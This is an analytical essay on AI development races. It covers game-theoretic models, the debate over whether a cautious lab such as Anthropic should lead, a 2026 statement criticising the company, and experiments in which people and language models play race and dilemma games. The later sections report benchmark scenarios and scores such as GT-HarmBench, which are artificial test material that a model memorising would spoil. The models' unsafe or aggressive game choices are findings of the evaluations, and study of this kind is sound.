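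If the two governments do want different things, they may have different incentives to race. Suppose that in Abraham and colleagues' model the cost of racing is 1 and being second is worth 2 to the United States, as before, but 7 to China, because China expects to do well by adopting AI that others invent. Racing alone would then gain China only 0.6, less than the cost, so China would hold back if it expected the United States to. But the United States gains by racing whatever China does, so it would race, and China would then do best to race too. American officials would see China racing and might conclude that it had always intended to.

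## Racing in order to keep the peace: the argument for a cautious leader

American officials who expect China to race whatever the United States does may decide that the safest course is to win. Some people who fear an AI disaster reason the same way about laboratories. They argue that if a careless laboratory is going to build advanced AI, a careful one should build it first and use the lead to make the technology safe and keep the peace.

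The idea is older than AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group, recounts that in 1945, soon after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb to disarm every country that would not form a close military alliance with it. Russell thought this might take one or two brief wars, after which "the peace of the world could be securely established". The United States never tried it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

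### The argument and its defenders

Amodei presents Anthropic as a middle way. He argues that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The company therefore tries to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially.

Amodei makes a version of the argument for states in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes a global coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would grow by making it "more and more attractive" to belong and less attractive to stay outside. Ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, the democracies would at least be well placed to contain the regimes that refused.

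This argument is close to what Ronald Reagan called peace through strength. Anthropic likewise says that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and that America and its allies start from "a position of great strength".

The argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build the technology anyway.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. The leader can spend its lead on caution, or trade it for an agreement.
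4. Competing gains more than it loses by speeding up the race.
5. Others will trust the leader's intentions.

### Would someone build it anyway?

It is hard to deny that the race would continue without any single laboratory. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on, probably with some of its staff. But each new competitor also makes this premise more true for the others. The commentator Liron Shapira, quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), complained that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

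The premise is weaker for the United States as a whole, because Chinese laboratories rely on American chips and ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. The article estimates that if they could not do this, they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as they are now. China would probably still build advanced AI without American help, but later.

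A project started out of fear of a rival can also continue after that fear has gone. Otto Frisch, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, explained that its scientists thought the Germans had very probably also had the idea of an atomic bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

### Does it matter who comes first?

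Amodei compares a country with powerful AI to an army of Second World War marines, and a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen. On this view, an authoritarian government that won the race could dominate its neighbours and make repression at home permanent.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. A small advantage in models would not obviously lead to military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

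According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, people who worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general came to worry about China in particular, and American export controls followed in October 2022.

Who wins the race matters if the winner keeps control of its AI, but makes little difference if it loses control. A government that answers to courts and voters is less likely to abuse decisive power, though Amodei also worries about abuses at home and wants new legal limits on what democratic governments can do with AI.

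The more a state cares who wins, the greater the risk of disaster it can justify taking to win. Suppose Washington values a safe American victory at 1, a safe Chinese victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, and thinks China would run a 10 percent risk of disaster. Letting China win is then worth 0.45. If racing guaranteed an American victory, Washington would prefer to race as long as the risk of disaster was below 55 percent. If it valued a safe Chinese victory at 0.8, the limit would be 28 percent.

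### What a lead can buy

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months, a quarter of that lead, making its systems safe. He added that this plan might prove futile. Today's lead is about six and a half months, and a quarter of that is only seven weeks. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, used a lead of six to nine months to argue for the opposite policy, saying that "every month counts".

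The leading American laboratories are even closer to each other. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to "burn its lead" on safety research. CA23, who criticizes this plan, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

American laboratories may be able to pause for longer than their lead over China without losing it. If Chinese laboratories advanced at only half their usual speed once they had no new American work to follow, they would need 13 months to close a lead of six and a half months. ChinaTalk's article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Withholding finished models might even preserve the gap, because Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from, but it would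 not slow the development of more capable models inside the American companies.

Parrack (2026) is also optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, a country can turn extra computing power into extra researchers. Estimates of the American advantage range from fivefold (Segal) to sixteenfold (80,000 Hours). Parrack considers ways it could disappear: China might pool its chips when American companies could not, or export controls might fail.

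The results from formal models are more mixed. In Roussel's model, a frontrunner with a large lead and enough fear of disaster can pause, but a laggard may then sprint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down only by letting its rival catch up, which a coalition that intends to stay ahead would refuse to do.

A leader could also trade its lead for an agreement. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but preserved each side's deterrent. In a passage quoted by The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

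But a cap that preserves a deterrent differs from one that preserves a lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten to hold China back. On that view, the lead is useful in negotiations only if Washington is willing to give up some of it.

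The United States proposed a trade of this kind in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side would go first, and the American monopoly on the bomb ended without an agreement.

### How much time the race uses up

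Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose a careless rival would build advanced AI in 24 months without competition. A cautious laboratory enters the race, which leads the rival to finish at month 16 instead. The cautious laboratory finishes at month 10 and spends its six-month lead on safety.

| | Nobody competes | The cautious laboratory competes |
|---|---|---|
| First advanced system exists | Month 24 | Month 10 |
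| Safety work on the finished system | None | 6 months |
| First system in use | Month 24 | Month 16 |

The world gains six months of careful work on a finished system, but that system exists after only 10 months instead of 24 and comes into use eight months sooner. Governments, researchers and the public therefore have less time to prepare.

Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how useful the six months are. Suppose a month of safety work on the finished system is worth k months of ordinary preparation. Competing helps only if 10 + 6k is at least 24, so k must be at least about 2.3. If the leader finishes at month 15 and has only one month for safety work, k must be at least 9. If competition did not speed up the rival at all, the leader would have 14 months and k would need to be only 1.

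There is good reason to think k is above 1. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are an almost endless source of insight. For technical research, a month with the real system may well be worth several without it. But laws, treaties and public debate mostly need time, and a system kept inside one laboratory does little to speed them up.

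The leader must also deal with the rival, whose system still arrives at month 16. Suppose the rival's risk of disaster is 30 percent if it finishes at month 24 without rushing, and 40 percent if it rushes to finish at month 16. The leader also runs some risk of its own, and may or may not be able to restrain the rival with a deal or a strong defence.

| Leader's own risk | Total risk if it surely restrains the rival | Total risk if it has an even chance | Chance of restraint needed for competing to help |
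|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 28% | 44% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 30% | 44% | 100% |

Competing makes the world safer only if the leader is much more careful than its rival and can also restrain it. A careful leader that cannot restrain its rival makes the world less safe, because its competing speeds the rival up.

Even the comparison with a 30 percent risk may make the leader's case for competing look stronger than it is. A developer with no close rival has less reason to cut corners, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it would choose complete safety. The case for competing is strongest if the rival would be careless even without competition, perhaps because it does not believe in the danger.

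### Why rivals may not trust the leader

A plan to win first and be generous afterwards looks threatening to everyone else. Rivals may attack first to avoid being dominated, and Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* warns that they have reason to do so even if the AI they fear is impossible to build. Einstein objected to a preventive war during the American nuclear monopoly partly because even a victory would have left Western Europe in ruins.

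Chinese commentators have already read Amodei's plan as a way to keep China down. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Amodei's coalition is open in principle to any country that meets its standards, and he supports an incident hotline with China. But he also wants to maintain export controls, and a government that uses AI for repression could join only by changing how it rules.

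Such a contest can raise enmity on both sides. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level depends on the ratio of its lead to enmity. A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 allow a safety level of 0.5. If export controls double both, the safety level stays the same. If talk of good and evil doubles only the enmity, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. Defenders of the coalition can reply that a wide enough lead brings complete safety however bitter the laggard is, but at an enmity of 0.8 the lead would have to be 0.8.

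The leader may also be wrong about itself. In 2017, the psychologists Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay found that almost everyone they studied overrated their own moral qualities compared with other people's. Having a side can distort judgment too. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs negotiated over the same lawsuit, and 28 percent failed to settle when they learned which side they were on before reading the case, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards.

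Every rival can argue that it would be the responsible leader. OpenAI's founders worried about leaving AI to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements over safety, and Chinese leaders can say that the world should not depend on American goodwill.

Suppose two laboratories are equally careful. Each would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it worked alone, and a 30 percent chance if it won a race. But each believes its own risk is half what it really is, so each thinks that entering the race and winning would cut the danger from 20 percent, the risk if the other worked alone, to 15 percent. Both enter, and the danger rises to 30 percent. Neither is lying or greedy, and an appeal to conscience would only encourage them, because each believes it is making a disaster less likely.

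A laboratory can partly guard against this by asking what evidence would convince a sceptical rival that it is safer, and by letting outsiders check that evidence. It could also set out in advance when it will stop racing and who else can decide that it is time to stop. Without such a rule, a leader can always find a reason to wait for the next model before using its lead to slow down.

### The statement against Anthropic

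On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories said that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of exploiting a reputation for safety while retreating from its promises and pushing for rules that would benefit it. They concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

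The signatories, who disagree about much else, include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Another signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, said in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders publicly warn of extinction but boast to prospective investors that self-improving AI is their "competitive advantage".

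Some of the charges are easy to support. Anthropic did withdraw its pledge to pause unilaterally. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company's filing with the American securities regulator described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and by September Claude was responsible for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions. A company that profits from this cycle has a strong reason to continue it.

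The charge about lobbying is more disputed. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei says the company helped pass safety laws in both states. Both accounts could be true, since a company can push for a milder bill and then support it. The American Conservative argues that strict rules would favour established companies over newcomers with less money to comply.

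Military work provides evidence on both sides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and several of its rivals once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course. But Anthropic was still in a legal battle with the White House in November over the restrictions it kept. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have dropped them.

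Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but Amodei set out the company's position later that month. He denied that a race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He argued that how dangerous AI is depends on how companies build it, and said Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. At the same time, he announced a six-week training delay, a small example of a leader giving up some of its lead to be cautious.

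Even some critics accept part of this defence. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices, and its commercial success gives it useful influence over policy. Albergotti, after years of judging corporate claims, believed that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". But Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned because he thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but does not think the company winning the race should decide its pace.

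Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe careful engineering and good intentions can do it. To people who think safety requires much more, being more careful than OpenAI is not enough. Showing that Anthropic is better than its rivals therefore does not answer the signatories.

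### Competing on safety instead

A laboratory can try to influence its rivals without racing them to superintelligence. It can publish safety methods, hire people who care about responsible practices, and adopt standards that customers then expect from everyone.

In the example race game, suppose that when only one player races, the racer loses staff and customers worth t to the cautious player. Racing alone is worth 4 − t, and holding back alone is worth t. If t is between 1 and 2, the game becomes a stag hunt. If t is above 2, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Unlike a fine, this reward does not need a government to impose it, but recruits and customers must be able to tell which laboratory is more careful.

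Public rankings can help cautious companies, and companies can improve their place in them. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and OpenAI took the lead in assessing risks after broadening its tests and working with more outside testers. But xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all received failing grades and stayed in business, so the reward for safety is still too small to persuade every company. Rankings may also encourage companies to improve what graders can see, such as published policies, and neglect the rest.

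Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether their planes arrive on time and have not crashed. Airlines compete, but they also share lessons from accidents, and regulators can ground an unsafe plane. Amodei wants regulators to have similar powers over AI models. A legal minimum for safety would prevent the most careless competitor from setting the standard for the rest.

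Even when laboratories compete on safety, there is still a case for leading. Amodei says that a company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards when it is ahead, though it can still do so to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that if second place also works, a company has less excuse for racing to superintelligence. Suppose that a laboratory's example would lower the industry's risk of disaster by 10 percentage points if it led and by 6 if it came second. Leading would then be worthwhile only if the extra speed added less than 4 points to the risk.

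## How people and language models behave in race games

The arguments so far rest on assumptions about how players choose. Experimenters have tested some of these assumptions by having people, and more recently language models, play similar games.

### What talking changes

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviews 35 years of published experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. The assumption of pure self-interest usually predicted the results badly, and it was worst at predicting the effect of language. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports that the chance to meet and talk raises the cooperation rate by 40 percentage points on average.

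To find out why, they had 334 people in Amsterdam play a prisoner's dilemma once, with a partner from another room. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 12 and the other got 0. The players were in groups that differed in what happened before the choice.

| Before choosing | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| No contact | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | Slightly above 21% |
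| Two minutes of talk, with promises forbidden | 43% |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% |

He and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the rise to people judging whether their partner would cooperate, and the rest to feeling bound by their own promises. Promises helped in both ways, because most people kept them, which made a promise good evidence that a partner would cooperate. People who had tested as selfish cooperated much less than others without contact, but the difference shrank or vanished once partners had met.

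Four assistants listened to the recordings to judge whether someone had made a promise, and all four agreed in only 56 percent of cases. Musk's "Dario is right" would also have been hard to classify.

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studies a game in which only one player can cheat. Player A can walk away, which leaves both with $5, or trust player B. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 five times out of six. An unlucky roll also leaves A with nothing, so A can't be sure that B cheated.

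When B could first send A a written note, the share of Bs who rolled the die rose from 44 to 67 percent. When walking away paid each player $7, the share rose from 25 to 49 percent. Across both versions, 79 percent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who could have promised but did not. People who already meant to roll were probably more likely to promise, but that alone would not have raised the overall share. Notes from A to B did not help, as only 39 percent of Bs rolled when A could write instead. A laboratory's own promise may therefore restrain it more than a rival's appeal would.

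Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt. Suppose B's guilt is worth half of A's disappointment. If A was certain that B would roll, A expected $10 on average, so cheating makes B feel $5 worth of guilt, more than the $4 B gains. If A thought B was only 60 percent likely to roll, A expected $6, so the guilt is worth only $3 and B cheats. On this account, a promise works by raising expectations, and public cynicism about AI companies' pledges would make those pledges easier to break.

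*Why do people keep their promises* (Vanberg, 2008) tested whether people keep promises because of this kind of guilt or because they simply want to keep their word. Changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises, so people seem to value keeping their word for its own sake. This motive is closer to a moral commitment because it does not depend on what anyone expects. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated that paper's experiment with a double-blind procedure and found statistically indistinguishable results, so people were not simply trying to look good to the experimenters.

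### Which moral motives fit people's choices

In the Amsterdam game, defecting raises a player's payoff by 4 and lowers the partner's by 8, whatever the partner does. An altruist therefore cooperates if it gives the partner's payoff a weight of at least 1/2, and *homo moralis* does so if k is at least 1/2. Judging the partner would not help either of them decide. But such judgments seem to explain most of the effect of talking, so many people must have some further motive, such as a wish to return trust or a dislike of being the only one who loses.

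*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) compared six models of people's motives. In the game, one player moved first and the other responded. Each subject chose a first move, said how they would respond to each possible first move by someone else, and guessed how others would respond.

This design helps separate motives because the second player knows what the first has done. In the race game, for example, a selfish second player always races, a moderate altruist copies the first player, and a strong enough *homo moralis* always holds back. According to the 2017 working paper, the six models differed clearly in how well they explained the choices, even after allowing for the number of adjustable parameters in each.

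Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger used people's choices in several social dilemmas to jointly estimate their Kantian morality and their concern for others' payoffs. The subjects varied widely but fell into two or three broad types. One type combined Kantian morality with a dislike of unequal outcomes, and another combined it with spite. A rival could therefore be willing to follow a rule it thinks everyone should follow and still be glad to see the other side lose.

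### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a version of the race in Han's evolutionary model. Each participant ran an imaginary company and faced one rival. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

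The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. In each round, the companies also earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe company earned 2.4 points and the safe one earned 0.6.

A winning company could still lose all its points. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing its points. Tied companies faced the same kind of risk, but a company that finished behind did not.

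These rules give the following average points for a nine-round race in which each company makes the same choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe (unsafe company, safe company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109, 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49, 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12, 5 |

At the lowest risk, two unsafe companies do slightly better than two safe ones, so racing is hardly a mistake. At the higher risks, two safe companies do much better. But unless a safe company responds in time, a rival that is unsafe in just one round out of nine wins the race and can expect about 99 points, even at the highest risk.

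Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished the experiment. After the first round, they chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher risk levels. They found no difference, so they added the 10 percent level. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

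The rival's last choice was a better predictor of what a player would do next. For a player who had just been safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. But in the type of analysis planned beforehand, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and that difference could have been due to chance.

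The evidence about the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were no more careful when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han call these results exploratory and warn against treating them as proof of cause and effect.

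The experiment also tests prudence more than concern for others, because an unsafe company risked only its own winnings and nobody had to weigh the danger to a rival or to outsiders.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose unsafe development. The last row gives the evolutionary model's prediction when successful strategies spread quickly.

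| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor these five language models showed the sharp shift to safe choices that the theory predicts at the highest risk. Fernández Domingos and Han came closer to the human results with a version of their model in which success matters little and players often change strategy at random.

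Claude Opus 5 responded sharply to risk, choosing the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This pattern also earns the most for two companies that play the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option in 22 percent of its decisions over the first five rounds.

A language model can match people's average rate of unsafe play without playing as they do. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe 54 percent of the time and people 56 percent. But the rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, and it was little help in predicting what GPT-5.4 nano would do. People also played in more varied ways. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three. A ministry that used such a model to play a foreign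 government in a simulation might misjudge how that government would react, even if the model's average was right.

Instructions had a very large effect. Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. The rate of unsafe choices was between 50 and 98 percentage points higher with the boldest attitude than with the most cautious, depending on the model. A leader may therefore get bold advice from a model simply because he describes himself as a bold competitor.

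It is uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent about how a round changed the state of the race and 17 percent about average payoffs. It was never unsafe when the story was about technology, but was unsafe about a third of the time under some other stories with the same rules. More capable models may understand the game much better. The table's figures for models each come from only 20 players, and developers have since released stronger models.

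Unsafe behavior did not rise steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies, so this is a poor test of the theory that more rivals make a race more dangerous.

### Strategic advice in high-stakes games

Officials and executives may ask language models what to do about a rival, so it matters what the models tend to recommend. *GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026, gave 15 models 1,535 invented dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose faster deployment.

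Each model played both sides. On average, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of cases, but the results depended heavily on the game and the model.

| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 9% | 2% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 31% | 20% |
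| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 79% | 54% |

More capable models did not consistently do better. Two governments that consulted different models about the same prisoner's dilemma could therefore get opposite advice. Results were about 6 points worse on average when the researchers paired different models with each other.

The models' choices also depended on how the game was described. Adding the payoffs as numbers to the story made the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less common in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken. When the prompt contained only the numbers, the models defected in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. An analyst who reduces a crisis to a payoff table before asking a model for advice may therefore get more aggressive advice.

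The researchers also told six of the models about arrangements that might help the two sides. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side, which raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62 to 93 percent. A selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma would ignore such a recommendation, so the models seem to have followed the mediator more than the payoffs, and rival governments may not do the same.

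Binding contracts helped by only 3 points overall, and they did harm in the game of chicken. When the models read that the other side would yield, they often pressed ahead, and mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent. Non-binding messages raised them to 26 percent. A believable promise to hold back is dangerous in chicken because the other side can take advantage of it, and here both sides could do so at once.

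Some of these results may depend on how the researchers made the test. GPT-5.1 both wrote the scenarios and filtered them for quality. The best joint outcome counts only the two players' payoffs, so it could still be bad for everyone else. Each model also chose only once, without the repeated dealings that help real rivals cooperate.

### Role-playing the race

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, teams play governments and AI companies over several imagined years while facilitators decide how events unfold. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators saw in 43 games held over four years. Races tended to destabilise the imagined world. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

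Such an exercise can bring up problems that a payoff table leaves out, such as a rival stealing a finished model, but it provides little evidence about how likely these problems are. The designers decide in advance how dangerous AI will be, so a race that ends in disaster partly reflects their assumptions. The exercise also has no comparison group, and people who sign up for a game about AI risk may worry about it more than most officials do.

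### From small games to governments and boards

Players in all the experiments with people had little to lose. Someone who gives up $4 to keep a promise might not give up $4 billion, and the experiments cannot show at what point between those sums people would stop acting on a moral preference. Sally found that in past experiments the size of the stakes did not affect cooperation in the direction expected of self-interested players, but those stakes were also tiny.

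The players were also unlike the people who run AI companies. Those in the AI race game were 28 or 29 years old on average, and 44 percent came from South Africa. Nobody had promoted them for beating rivals, and no investors could replace them for being too careful.

Players in the experiment knew much more about their situation than AI developers do. They knew the maximum risk exactly and saw their rival's progress and last choice after every round. AI developers disagree widely about the danger and may hide their best models for months. If people copy a rival's carelessness mainly when they can see it, secrecy might slow the spread of unsafe choices. But it could also lead companies to assume the worst of each other. The experiment did not test which effect is stronger.

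Risks of 60 and 90 percent produced the same behaviour, which is weak evidence that more alarming estimates alone would not slow a race. It is weak because the danger fell only on the player who took the risk, and the prize was £2. A government that believed its whole country was at risk might react very differently.

The findings about promises probably apply best to small meetings between leaders who will carry out the promises themselves. A chief executive who gives a rival his word may feel bound by it, but a board can spread responsibility for breaking it so widely that no member feels much guilt. In Amsterdam, two minutes of private, unrestricted talk worked best, but two chief executives who used that time to agree on a slowdown could face an antitrust case.
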